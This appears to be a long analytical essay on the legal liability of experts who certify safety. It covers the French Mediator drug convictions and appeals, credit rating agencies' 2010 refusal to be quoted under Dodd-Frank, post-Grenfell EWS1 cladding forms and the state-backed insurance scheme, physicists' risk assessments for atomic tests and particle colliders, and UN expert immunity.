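Prosecutors charged nine people with offences against probity (honesty in public office), and the court convicted four. Jean-Michel Alexandre had directed drug evaluation at the agency until 2000 and then advised Servier without waiting the three years the law required. He received an 18-month suspended sentence and a €30,000 fine. Jacques Massol, a former member of the national health authority, received the same penalty for the same reason. Bernard Rouveix, a former agency expert, received a one-year suspended sentence and a €30,000 fine for illegally acquiring benefits. The court also convicted a former Servier official as Alexandre's accomplice.

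The court acquitted the other five. According to *France's Mediator° trial reveals a cosy relationship*, the judges acquitted defendants because too much time had passed, there was no proof, or they had declared their interests.

The court convicted none of the agency's experts or officials of manslaughter. It punished individuals for improper dealings with the company, and the agency itself for failing to act. An expert who was badly wrong about Mediator but had no undeclared ties to Servier therefore had little to fear from this verdict. A payment is also easier to prove than one person's contribution to a delay involving dozens of people.

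### The appeals

Prosecutors, Servier and some of the victims appealed, and the case returned to court in 2023. The agency attended only because of claims for damages. In December the Cour d'appel de Paris (2023) upheld the convictions of Servier and its former second-in-command, Jean-Philippe Seta, for aggravated deception and manslaughter. It also convicted them of obtaining Mediator's authorisations by fraud, from the first in 1974 to the last renewal in 2007. The court fined six Servier companies a total of €9.2 million and ordered them to pay more than €415 million to health insurers, which had reimbursed patients for the drug. It sentenced Seta to four years, three of them suspended and one to be served at home with an electronic tag.

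Servier and Seta took the case to France's highest court, according to *Mediator° disaster* (2024), which translates parts of the appeal judgment. These passages describe how the company left out studies that mentioned appetite suppression and removed revealing lines and tables from others. The appeal court held that Servier should have warned the agency about lung disease by 1995 and heart valve disease by 1997.

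The agency could have used these findings in its own defence, since it is harder to blame a regulator for missing what a company hid from it. But the 1971 study was public, and the agency knew that the two related drugs had left the market. American prosecutors treated the FAA's staff as misled by Boeing, whereas in France the agency was both a victim of Servier's deception and guilty of failing to see through it.

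Compensation has mostly gone through a separate scheme under ONIAM, a public body that handles compensation for medical accidents. By Servier's (2026) own count, patients had submitted 10,241 claims to ONIAM by the end of June 2026, and ONIAM's experts had examined 9,800. Another 1,183 claims had gone to the civil courts, where judges or court experts had examined 993 and attributed the illness to Mediator in 263.

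### Delay under American law

Mediator's victims would probably have struggled to win damages from the American government. The Berkovitz family had also argued that officials were wrong not to revoke Lederle's licence, but the U.S. Supreme Court declined to consider this because the lower courts had not addressed it. Deciding whether to withdraw a drug means weighing its benefits to patients against uncertain harms, and government lawyers could plausibly call that a policy judgment. The exception for policy judgments would probably bar the claim, however long the agency had waited, unless a rule required withdrawal once certain evidence appeared.

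The American approach lets officials approve a useful product under uncertainty without worrying that a jury will later disagree. It also protects an agency that repeats a bad judgment as evidence against that judgment accumulates. The French court concluded that by September 1998 the agency had only one acceptable choice. That approach gives patients more protection, but judges who know about the deaths may think the warnings were clearer than they were.

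The French approach also leaves certifiers exposed long after they sign. The agency's conviction required proof only that it had failed to respond when the evidence changed, not that the original authorisation was careless. A panel that disbanded after certifying a technology could not respond to later warnings, so a government would have to give that job, and the liability for it, to somebody else.

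## Certifiers who stopped signing

It is hard to find out how many experts decline to certify because they fear being taken to court, as the defendants in L'Aquila, Brumadinho and Paris were. A refusal rarely leads to a court case, and the expert may not give the real reason for it.

Two episodes come close to natural experiments, in which an outside event changes people's circumstances and lets researchers compare their behaviour before and after. In 2010 the US Congress made credit rating agencies liable for ratings quoted in the documents for public sales of securities, and the agencies immediately refused to let sellers quote them. In Britain, after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, surveyors struggled to get insurance for assessing the outer walls of blocks of flats, and thousands of owners could not sell. The American episode is easier to interpret because little changed apart from the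 law, which changed overnight.

### Rule 436(g)

Credit rating agencies certify financial safety. They grade securities by how likely investors are to get their money back, with AAA as the top grade, and the seller usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave AAA grades to many securities backed by American home loans. By the end of 2017, around 30 to 35 per cent of such AAA-rated securities issued over a ten-year period had defaulted, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022).

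Investors who sued the rating agencies rarely succeeded. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) explains that the agencies had traditionally persuaded courts that ratings were opinions, protected by the constitution as free speech. An investor therefore had to prove that an agency knew its rating was false or recklessly ignored whether it was accurate.

A stricter rule applies to the documents that a seller files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before offering securities to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over false statements in these documents. Experts, such as auditors, who consent to the use of their work there share the liability. An expert can avoid liability by showing that he investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds for believing what he said, but in an ordinary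 negligence case the claimant has to prove that the expert was careless.

From 1982 the SEC's rule 436(g) exempted officially recognised rating agencies from section 11. Sellers could quote their ratings without their consent, and the law did not treat the agencies as experts. Smaller agencies without official recognition never had this protection. Even so, Partnoy found no case in which a court had held a smaller agency liable under section 11 (*What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, 2017).

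The SEC raised the possibility of repealing the rule in October 2009, and the rating agencies threatened to stop providing ratings if they became liable as experts. Congress repealed it anyway in section 939G of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the 2008 financial crisis.

### Two days in July 2010

President Obama signed the Act on 21 July 2010, and the repeal took effect the next day. Standard & Poor's, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS refused to let sellers print their ratings in public offering documents.

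Companies selling ordinary bonds could leave the rating out of their documents, but SEC rules required sellers of asset-backed securities to disclose any rating the sale depended on, and they now needed the agency's consent to do so. Ford's lending arm, for example, sells investors the right to the repayments on bundles of car loans. Its planned sale of $1.08 billion was off by the end of Wednesday, along with one by another seller, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*. Treasury & Risk's *Raters strike before ink is dry* (2010) describes the whole market for new asset-backed securities as frozen.

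SEC staff sent Ford Motor Credit a "no-action letter" promising not to recommend enforcement against sellers of asset-backed securities who left out credit ratings. Ford completed its sale later that month.

The six-month waiver was due to expire on 24 January 2011, but on 23 November 2010 the staff extended it "pending further notice". According to the letter granting the extension, the SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010), the agencies were still refusing consent, and without a waiver nobody could sell these securities in registered public offerings. A House committee approved a bill to restore rule 436(g) in July 2011, according to the law firm Orrick, but it never became law. The waiver was still in force in January 2022, when Americans for Financial Reform and other critics asked the SEC to withdraw it.

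### What the agencies refused to do

The new liability explains the refusal well. Ford's car loans had not become riskier between Tuesday and Thursday, and the agencies employed the same analysts. The agencies were also not warning investors about the loans, since the sale went ahead once Ford no longer had to quote the agencies.

The rating agencies went on rating securities and collecting fees, but refused to be legally responsible as experts for what they said. Schools would presumably stop hiring a lift inspector who told them a lift was safe but declined to sign the certificate. Sellers of securities had less choice, because many financial rules refer to ratings from recognised agencies. Partnoy argues that a rating therefore works as a licence to enter the market, which sellers need even if the rating contains little information.

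It is also hard to tell whether the agencies refused because they feared liability or because they were bargaining. They had announced their threat in advance, and all the large ones carried it out together, so Ford could not turn to a rival. Partnoy calls this a game of chicken that the SEC lost. He doubts that the market would have failed, since a smaller agency might have accepted liability to win business. He is a long-standing critic of the agencies and signed the 2022 letter, but his doubt is reasonable. The SEC gave way after about a day, so nobody knows how long the agencies would have held out if refusing had cost them their fees.

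Auditors accept liability under section 11 as a normal part of their work, so the risk of being sued does not by itself drive certifiers away. The rating agencies may have refused because they doubted they could prove to a court that they had investigated reasonably. If they did, their record on home loans justified the doubt, and investors could correctly take the refusal as evidence that the ratings were poor.

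The agencies have a better excuse, which is that a rating is a forecast, while an auditor mostly checks figures about the past. A court judging a forecast already knows how things turned out. The agencies also had no experience of this liability. They pulled back because they found it difficult to assess, according to Asset Securitization Report's *SEC Gives Six-Month Reprieve To Rating Agencies*. An engineer who declares that a dam will hold is also forecasting, and may find the risk of a lawsuit just as hard to estimate.

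### Gloomier ratings

The Dodd-Frank Act also increased the agencies' liability in a way they could not avoid by refusing to be quoted. Investors bringing fraud claims now had to show only that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate properly, rather than that it knew its rating was false or did not care whether it was true.

Dimitrov and colleagues studied how this affected ratings of corporate bonds, using data from 2006 to 2012. An agency that rates a bond too highly may be sued when the borrower defaults, but hardly anyone sues over a rating that was too low. Greater liability might therefore make agencies more careful, or only more pessimistic.

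The results suggest that the agencies became more pessimistic. After the Act, the odds that a bond received a "speculative" grade, meaning the agency considered it risky, were 1.19 times as high as before, with other factors held constant. The odds of a false warning, which the study defines as a speculative grade for a bond that does not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. Investors also reacted less to downgrades. Before the Act, a company's share price fell by about 2.5 per cent after a downgrade, compared with about 1.2 per cent once the Act was in place.

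A false warning about a bond is similar to refusing to certify a safe technology, but the study defines false warnings too broadly. It counts speculative grades on bonds that did not default within twelve months, and an agency can sensibly give that grade without expecting a default so soon. Share prices are better evidence because they show how seriously investors took downgrades.

The Act applied to all the major agencies at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. The agencies also had reputations to repair after the crisis. The researchers controlled for the state of the economy and got similar results. They found the largest effects in industries where Moody's and Standard & Poor's faced little competition from Fitch and so had the most future business to lose. This is consistent with the agencies fearing either lost lawsuits or damaged reputations.

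*The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies' Reliance* (2022) found a similar change in upgrades, with agencies waiting for more quarters of good financial results before raising a rating once the Act had passed. So liability probably made the agencies slower to give good grades, though neither study shows that it made them stop rating bonds. Dimitrov and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to complex securities like those at the centre of the crisis.

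### The form that lenders wanted

In June 2017, a fire spread through combustible cladding on the outer walls of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. Mortgage lenders realised that flats in other blocks might need expensive repairs. In 2019 the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) and two lenders' associations introduced the EWS1 form, named after a building's "external wall system". A qualified assessor uses the form to state whether the walls are likely to need work because of the fire risk. Each form is valid for five years.

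The form is meant to help lenders judge whether repairs might reduce a flat's value. The law does not require it, and RICS stresses that it is not a fire safety certificate. But owners who could not get a form their lender wanted were often unable to sell or remortgage, so in practice the assessor's signature worked much like a permit.

The EWS1 form was originally meant for buildings over 18 metres tall. Lenders then began asking for it on lower blocks, largely because of government advice that ministers withdrew in early 2022. Building, a construction magazine, reported at the time that thousands of homeowners were effectively trapped. Seven lenders told the housing ministry that they carried out 54,000 valuations of flats between April and June 2022 and required a form or an equivalent for 9 per cent of them, or almost 5,000 (DLUHC, *EWS1 or equivalent lender data on mortgage valuations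 for flats*, 2022).

That figure does not measure how many owners were stuck, because it includes flats in buildings that already had a form and leaves out people who had given up trying to sell.

### Why owners could not get one

Many qualified professionals could not buy insurance for these assessments, according to the Government Actuary's Department's *Enabling flat sales in high-rise buildings*. A mistake about one building could affect every flat in it, and lenders might claim for losses on dozens of mortgages. RICS sets insurance requirements for the firms it regulates, so a surveyor without suitable cover might have to turn down the work even if he was confident that the walls were safe.

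Surveyors therefore lack insurance partly because insurers fear liability. A surveyor may be willing to sign but unable to, because an underwriter who has never seen the building does not want to pay for the surveyor's mistakes. Governments that want experts to certify something would then have to reassure insurers as well as experts.

Suitable people were also in short supply. When the government later offered its own insurance, it accepted only engineers from the Institution of Fire Engineers and people who had completed a RICS training course. Five months after the launch, the government was still considering whether to admit structural engineers, according to their professional body (IStructE, 2023). Insurance would not have ended this shortage quickly, because people had to train first.

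Some of the buildings were also dangerous. The form lets an assessor report that the walls need work, and a flat in such a building may be as hard to sell as one with no form. In those cases the certifier had done his job, and the owner's problem was the cladding. In October 2026 the government was monitoring 4,697 residential blocks for possible cladding work, 12 per cent more than in January (Loc, 2026, *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow*). Not all of them will need repairs, and the list is longer because the regulator was taking 33 weeks to approve work. But with so many blocks under suspicion nine years after the fire, a surveyor who hesitated to pass a building in 2020 may well have been right.

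Some assessors fell between these cases, recommending unnecessary repairs to protect themselves. The government evidently suspected this, since it wanted its insurance to give assessors the confidence to carry out "proportionate" surveys, according to RICS's *New government-backed PII scheme for surveyors conducting EWS1*. Nobody has published figures that separate sales blocked by defensive recommendations from those blocked by missing insurance, too few assessors or unsafe walls, so the share due to fear is unknown.

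### The state-backed indemnity

The government announced on 10 February 2021 that it would back insurance for assessors, but the scheme did not open until 26 September 2022. A private insurer, SCOR UK, issued the policies, and the state promised to cover whatever the insurer had to pay out. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2022), ministers told Parliament that this liability was unlimited, with expected losses of around £100 million. They intended the premiums to cover the whole cost.

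An assessor bought one policy for each building and paid once. The ministry's summary of the scheme, by DLUHC, sets out the limits:

| Height of building | Maximum cover |
|---|---|
| 11 to 18 metres | £2 million |
| 18 to 30 metres | £5 million |
| Over 30 metres | £10 million |

In return, assessors had to use a standard contract, follow PAS 9980, a published method for judging the fire risk of outer walls, and submit every form for audit.

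The policy covered civil claims and the cost of defending them. The summary lists no cover for criminal proceedings, and the policy excluded any use of the assessment other than for valuing property. It apparently protected assessors against claims by lenders and owners who lost money, but not against the legal consequences of a fatal fire, so it would have done little for an assessor who mainly feared prison.

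The scheme was meant to run for five years but closed on 30 October 2023, after thirteen months. In March 2025 the building safety minister told Parliament that assessors had bought fewer policies than expected (Norris, 2025, *Update to Contingent Liability arising from the EWS1 Professional Indemnity Insurance Scheme*). He did not say how many, but said that claims could not exceed £70 million. That maximum was less than the state had originally expected to lose. If it is simply the sum of the policy limits, the scheme insured between 7 and 35 buildings.

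Because so few assessors paid premiums, taxpayers may have to cover part of any claim, and claims remain possible until 2038.

### Why so few assessors bought it

Norris gave two reasons for closing the scheme. Insurers had returned to the market with wider cover at competitive prices, and lenders were relying less on the forms.

The first reason is plausible. PAS 9980 came out in early 2022, before the scheme opened, and gave assessors an agreed method. It also helped insurers predict how a court would judge an assessor's care. The engineers at Brumadinho had no comparable rule for liquefaction and had to choose their own minimum factor of safety.

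The second reason has weaker support. From January 2023, according to the surveying firm Harris Associates, major lenders agreed to consider mortgages on buildings in England over 11 metres tall if a developer or a government fund would pay for repairs, or if the law protected the flat's owner from the cost. A lender with such a guarantee has less need to know the state of the walls. But MHCLG's *EWS1 or equivalent Lender Data on Mortgage Valuations for flats* (2025) reports that lenders still required a form or equivalent for 9 per cent of flat valuations in the last quarter of 2024, the same share as in the spring of 2022, and for 47 per cent in buildings of seven or more storeys. Only five lenders were still supplying data, and some of these buildings already had forms, so new requests could have fallen even though the overall share had not. The ministry then stopped publishing the figures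 because they revealed little about whether owners could get mortgages.

The scheme's terms may also have put people off. Few were eligible, and the cover was less useful than an ordinary policy because it applied only to mortgage valuations.

The shortage of insurance had eased by the time the government offered an indemnity, so the low take-up is poor evidence that assessors do not care about indemnities. If the scheme had opened in February 2021, when many assessors could not get insurance elsewhere, its sales would have shown much more clearly how far liability was holding them back.

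### Asking for fewer signatures

Officials in both countries dealt with the refusals partly by reducing the need for certificates. The SEC let sellers leave ratings out, and four years later it stopped using ratings to decide which asset-backed securities qualify for a faster form of public sale, according to SEC (2014). SEC (2025) reports that the public market for securities backed by car loans and credit card debt has stayed active. No private firm has registered a sale of securities backed by home loans since 2013, but the industry often blames this on a different rule, which can require up to 270 pieces of information about each mortgage.

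In Britain, new RICS guidance for valuers takes effect on 1 November 2026. Under it, they should request an EWS1 form only if they have a clear reason. According to RICS's *Basis for conclusions* (2026), the guidance refers to a "significant amount of cladding" for buildings of five or six storeys because small panels had been triggering unnecessary requests. In some circumstances, a valuer can instead accept a summary of another kind of wall appraisal if a suitably qualified professional has signed it. Lenders can still set stricter rules.

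Dropping a certificate works reasonably well if the person relying on it can get the information or protection elsewhere. Investors can look up a rating that is missing from the sale documents, and a lender may accept faulty cladding if a developer has promised to replace it. But residents still need someone to judge whether the cladding is safe. RICS advises buyers to ask for the building's fire risk assessment, which a professional still has to carry out.

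## Physicists who certified that experiments would not destroy the Earth

Physicists have had to vouch for the safety of experiments that might, if they went wrong, destroy the Earth. They did so for nuclear explosions in the 1940s, for a particle collider on Long Island around 2000, and for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva in 2003 and 2008. None of these assurances has so far proved wrong. Because such a disaster would leave no claimants or courts, opponents of the colliders had to sue in advance.

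### Igniting the atmosphere

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, wondered whether an explosion could set fire to the air. Nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, which would heat more air and spread the reaction around the world. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller analysed the danger in laboratory report LA-602, dated 1946.

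They compared how fast the nitrogen would produce energy with how fast the hot air would lose it. The reaction could spread only if the nitrogen produced energy faster, and hot air loses energy quickly as radiation. Wherever they were unsure of a quantity, they chose the most dangerous value. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank at extreme temperatures, which they found disquieting, but only bombs far larger than those then planned could heat enough air to such temperatures.

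The three worked for the laboratory whose bombs they were assessing, yet they were frank about their doubts. They thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but said that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that further work was highly desirable.

Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck in an interview published in 1959 that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in LA-602 from which anyone could derive such a figure. He asked Hans Bethe, a leading Los Alamos physicist, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head"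 and that it was "far, far too large". If Compton did use three in a million as his limit, he set it himself, and the public learned of it fourteen years after the test.

### Strange matter on Long Island

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together. Walter Wagner, a reader of *Scientific American*, asked in a letter to the magazine whether the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but that it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. A strangelet of the wrong kind could convert every nucleus it touched into the same kind of matter, until the Earth was a dense ball about a hundred metres across. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but journalists were soon asking about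 it.

The laboratory's director commissioned a report from four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek. The revised version, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, explains that a catastrophe could happen only if strange matter were stable, small lumps of it lasted long enough and carried a negative charge, and the collider could make one. The panel gave reasons to doubt each of these conditions and saw no need to delay the opening. Three theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, also concluded that the collider was safe.

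Both groups had a stake in the outcome. The law professor Eric Johnson writes in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that members of the Brookhaven panel were planning experiments at the collider. The CERN theorists worked for a laboratory that intended to carry out similar collisions. However, *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that they also had a reason to find fault, because CERN was Brookhaven's rival and might have gained from a delay.

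### Black holes near Geneva

CERN built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to collide protons at seven times the energy of its nearest rival. In 1999 physicists argued that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 theorists showed that the LHC might make one if space has extra dimensions. A study group set up by CERN concluded in 2003 that such black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, a process the physicist Stephen Hawking had predicted. In 2004 William Unruh, an expert on the subject, raised doubts about Hawking's prediction.

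CERN then needed a better argument, and Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano supplied one in a long technical paper in 2008. A new CERN safety group drew on it. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, confirmed that the collisions posed no danger. The case about black holes had three layers:

1. Several physical theories imply that the black holes would decay rapidly.
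2. If they did not decay, they would probably keep an electric charge. Matter would then slow down the ones that cosmic rays make, and these would already have stopped inside the Earth.
3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than it has left, or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) criticises the physicists for replacing each safety argument with another when new theory undermined it. The criticism is fair for the 1999 claim but less fair for evaporation, which was still the first argument in 2008. The later arguments were there in case it failed.

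The independence of the two 2008 papers is harder to defend. Johnson reports that everyone who wrote them had a tie to CERN, and Mangano co-wrote both. Johnson thinks it would be a huge scandal if a drug company had its own employees certify a medicine in this way. CERN could have recruited outside particle physicists, though they would have been difficult to find because CERN says that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research. It could also have recruited astrophysicists such as Rainer Plaga, who had published a critique of the Giddings and Mangano paper.

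### The test that nature had already run

The physicists' best evidence came from cosmic rays, fast particles that strike everything in space. For billions of years, some have hit the Earth with higher collision energies than the LHC can reach. The Earth, the Sun and the stars have survived, so Ellis and colleagues concluded that such collisions cannot be dangerous.

The argument is strongest against the most extreme scenario, in which a collision changes empty space into a different state and destroys the universe. According to a 1983 estimate, about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had already occurred close enough for their effects to have reached the Earth. Brookhaven planned about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions. Dividing the second number by the first gives an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the risk.

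Nature supplied this test because colliders repeat something that happens without them. A panel certifying superintelligence would have no such record to consult.

Cosmic-ray collisions are an imperfect match for collider experiments. Debris from two beams meeting head-on may end up almost at rest, whereas debris from a cosmic ray hitting a stationary nucleus on the Moon flies onwards, and a strangelet might break up before it could do any harm. The CERN theorists therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into newly forming stars and eventually blow them up, and astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. Jaffe and colleagues found a gap in this argument too, because a strangelet that decayed fairly quickly would never reach a star but could still do damage at Brookhaven. They conceded that, under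 worst-case assumptions, observation alone could not provide a wholly satisfactory limit on the risk, but they considered those assumptions contrived and relied mainly on theory.

Giddings and Mangano based their argument about black holes on eight white dwarfs, which are dead stars dense enough to stop a fast black hole. According to Johnson, the observations of five of these stars came from a single 2007 paper.

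### How small a risk is small enough?

The CERN theorists calculated that the risk of a rapid strangelet disaster during Brookhaven's ten-year programme was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million. They called this limit safe and stringent. Kent multiplied it by the world's population at the time:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ people = 120 expected deaths

He argued that the limit was not reassuring enough by itself, because no government would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. The weakest limit in the revised Brookhaven report, one in 100,000, would allow 60,000 expected deaths.

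Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN team, called this multiplication "absurd". The result is not a forecast, because the limit is only the highest risk that the evidence does not rule out, and Kent accepts that the true risk may be zero. But anyone who offers that limit as sufficient reassurance should be willing to go ahead with the experiment even if the risk is that high.

Kent also found that the physicists had misread their own results. The CERN theorists wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years, although their figures were consistent with a high probability that it would destroy the Earth in that time. The first version of the Brookhaven report described a risk limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the panel removed the phrase, recalculated the limits and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable.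 Kent understood that the US government had approved the collider partly on the basis of the first version. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to that version.

The panel could reply that its case never depended on these limits. But certifying an experiment as safe requires a standard for acceptable risk, and nobody had set one. Kent tried to derive one from British rules on nuclear waste, under which the yearly risk of killing about five people must not exceed one in a million. Scaling this to the death of the whole population gives a maximum risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting future generations would lower it to 10⁻²².

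Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a looser standard, the "asteroid test", which would allow a risk smaller than that of human extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent answers that the unavoidable risk from asteroids does not justify adding an avoidable one. He also considers the objection that his method ignores the benefits of research. He accepts that benefits might justify taking a risk, but says they cannot make it negligible, which is how the physicists had described it. He wanted the limit agreed before anyone proposed an experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to debate the safety case.

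### The chance that the argument is wrong

It may be impossible to show that a risk is as low as 10⁻¹⁵, because the people doing the calculation are much more likely than that to have made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

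P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and that the risk of disaster is one in a thousand if it is. Then:

P(disaster) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed, so lowering the estimate to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

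Some evidence indicates how likely a safety argument is to be flawed. One study estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinised as closely as those in leading journals. The CERN theorists' argument about strangelets had around 30 steps, and a one in 10,000 risk at each would give an overall chance of error of about 0.3 per cent. In 1954, designers at Los Alamos made a serious mistake of this kind when they left the reactions of one form of lithium out of their model of a hydrogen bomb. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

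The other number, the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed, is close to a guess, and Ord and colleagues call it the hardest part of the formula to estimate. It depends largely on how plausible the disaster was before anyone wrote a safety report, since a flawed safety argument does not make the technology itself more dangerous. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case for the Brookhaven collider, which had opened five years earlier. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year, so the safety case's conclusion held up.

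Ord and colleagues also applied the formula to the LHC. If society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster if the argument were flawed would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no basis for such confidence and thought the 2008 report should not be the final word. They did praise the report for using more than one argument, because an independent second argument gives protection in some of the cases where the first fails. They recommended appointing a team to argue that the experiment is dangerous. Kent had taken that role in an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*.

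### Suing before the end of the world

Opponents of the LHC went to court in at least four places. According to Johnson, a Swiss court dismissed a case in 2008 because treaties protect CERN from legal process. In Germany, plaintiffs tried to make the government use its CERN membership to stop the collider from running at full power. They failed, and in early 2009 their appeal was before the Federal Constitutional Court. The European Court of Human Rights refused to order a temporary halt, in a short email that gave no reasons.

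Wagner, whose letter had started the strangelet scare, sued the US Department of Energy in Hawaii with a co-plaintiff, Luis Sancho. They argued that the government had to prepare an environmental impact statement because it had helped pay for the collider. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case because American involvement was too slight to give her jurisdiction. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested that the plaintiffs pursue it through politics. A victory would only have paused American participation while officials wrote the statement.

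CERN's agreements with its host countries, Switzerland and France, give it immunity and make its buildings and archives inviolable. In return, CERN must offer some way of settling private disputes, such as arbitration, but it largely controls the form. Johnson thinks American courts could have heard a case against CERN itself, because it relies on a laboratory in Illinois to process its data. Intergovernmental organisations normally have this kind of immunity, and CERN had it decades before anyone worried about black holes. In practice, the immunity meant that CERN could certify its own experiment without any court in its host countries reviewing the decision.

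### What a judge could examine

By late 2009 no court had ruled on whether the LHC was dangerous. Johnson wanted to work out how a judge could do so.

Negligence law normally requires an injury, and judges seldom forbid an activity merely because it might cause one. In a 1946 exception, an American appeals court said that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds" and overturned a lower court's refusal to stop coal mining that might have caused a landslide onto a railway.

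A judge asked to halt an experiment before a full trial would compare the harm on each side and consider whether the plaintiffs had raised serious questions. The comparison of harms favors the plaintiffs, since the destruction of the Earth would be far worse than a halted experiment. Deciding whether their questions are serious requires an understanding of physics that judges lack, and the usual tests for expert evidence give little help. One test is whether a theory can be tested, but the only way to prove the critics right would be to run the experiment and destroy the Earth. Another is whether the scientific community accepts the theory, but that community's judgment is what the plaintiffs dispute.

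Cost-benefit analysis did not give a reliable answer either. Judge Richard Posner had calculated that the Brookhaven collider would lose society $100million, assuming that the research brought in $250 million a year and that a life was worth $50,000. Johnson changed these figures to $350 million and $35,000, which were no less reasonable, and calculated a gain of $1.1 billion.

He therefore proposed that judges examine the people and their methods, and ask four questions:

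1. Is the underlying theory too new or unsettled to rely on?
2. Could the scientists have made mistakes in their data, calculations or assumptions?
3. Could group loyalty or wishful thinking have misled honest people?
4. Did the assessors have an interest in the outcome?

A judge could halt an experiment on one or more of these grounds. Johnson's provisional answers were unfavourable to CERN. He thought a disaster unlikely but plausible enough to deserve a hearing, and took no position on whether to stop the collider.

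Judges could answer these questions fairly well, because they are used to reading internal documents and questioning witnesses about their motives. But the answers would help them see how an assessment might have gone wrong, and give them little idea of how dangerous the experiment is. Research at the frontier will nearly always do badly on the first question, and most people qualified to assess it will do badly on the fourth. Some of Johnson's evidence is also thin. For example, he suggests that a joke John Ellis made to colleagues about his laser pointer was a warning against dissent.

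Under Johnson's approach, a court could also demand assessors' emails about their ties to the laboratory before an experiment began. Those ties could be enough for the court to stop the experiment, even if the assessors' physics was correct. At Brumadinho, by contrast, the engineers' emails about keeping Vale's business became evidence only after 270 people had died.

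## Experts who serve the United Nations and its AI panel

A court would find it much harder to obtain the emails of a scientist working for the United Nations. A 1946 treaty makes UN experts' papers inviolable and prevents national courts from trying the experts over what they say, write or do on a UN mission. None of the experts and officials who stood trial over L'Aquila, Brumadinho or Pohang had comparable protection. CERN had immunity, but under separate agreements.

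A UN scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, both provide international expert assessments of AI. Neither certifies anything. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations probably protects the panel's members but not the experts who wrote the report.

### What section 22 covers

The preamble to the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (United Nations, 1946) provides that officials and national representatives have the immunity they need to do their work independently. Section 22 applies the same principle to experts who carry out missions for the UN but are not on its staff.

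During a mission, the authorities may not arrest or detain the expert. Section 22 also gives immunity from "legal process of every kind" for words and acts in the course of the mission, which rules out both a manslaughter charge and a claim for damages. This immunity from legal process continues after the mission ends, so an expert who signed a certificate on a UN mission in 2027 would still have it if the technology first caused harm in 2047.

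The immunity belongs to the UN, however, and section 23 gives the Secretary-General the right and the duty to waive it, without the expert's consent, if he thinks the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. If a false clearance had killed thousands of people, their governments would ask for a waiver, and the expert's freedom could depend on how one official weighed justice against the UN's ability to recruit experts in future.

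People can still pursue a claim against an expert who has immunity. The UN climate convention (UNFCCC) secretariat's *Privileges and immunities for individuals serving on constituted bodies* (2005) explains that the immunity applies only to national courts. If the Secretary-General does not waive it, the UN must settle the dispute by negotiation or, if that fails, by a binding method, usually arbitration. A victim might therefore still get compensation, but arbitrators cannot impose prison sentences.

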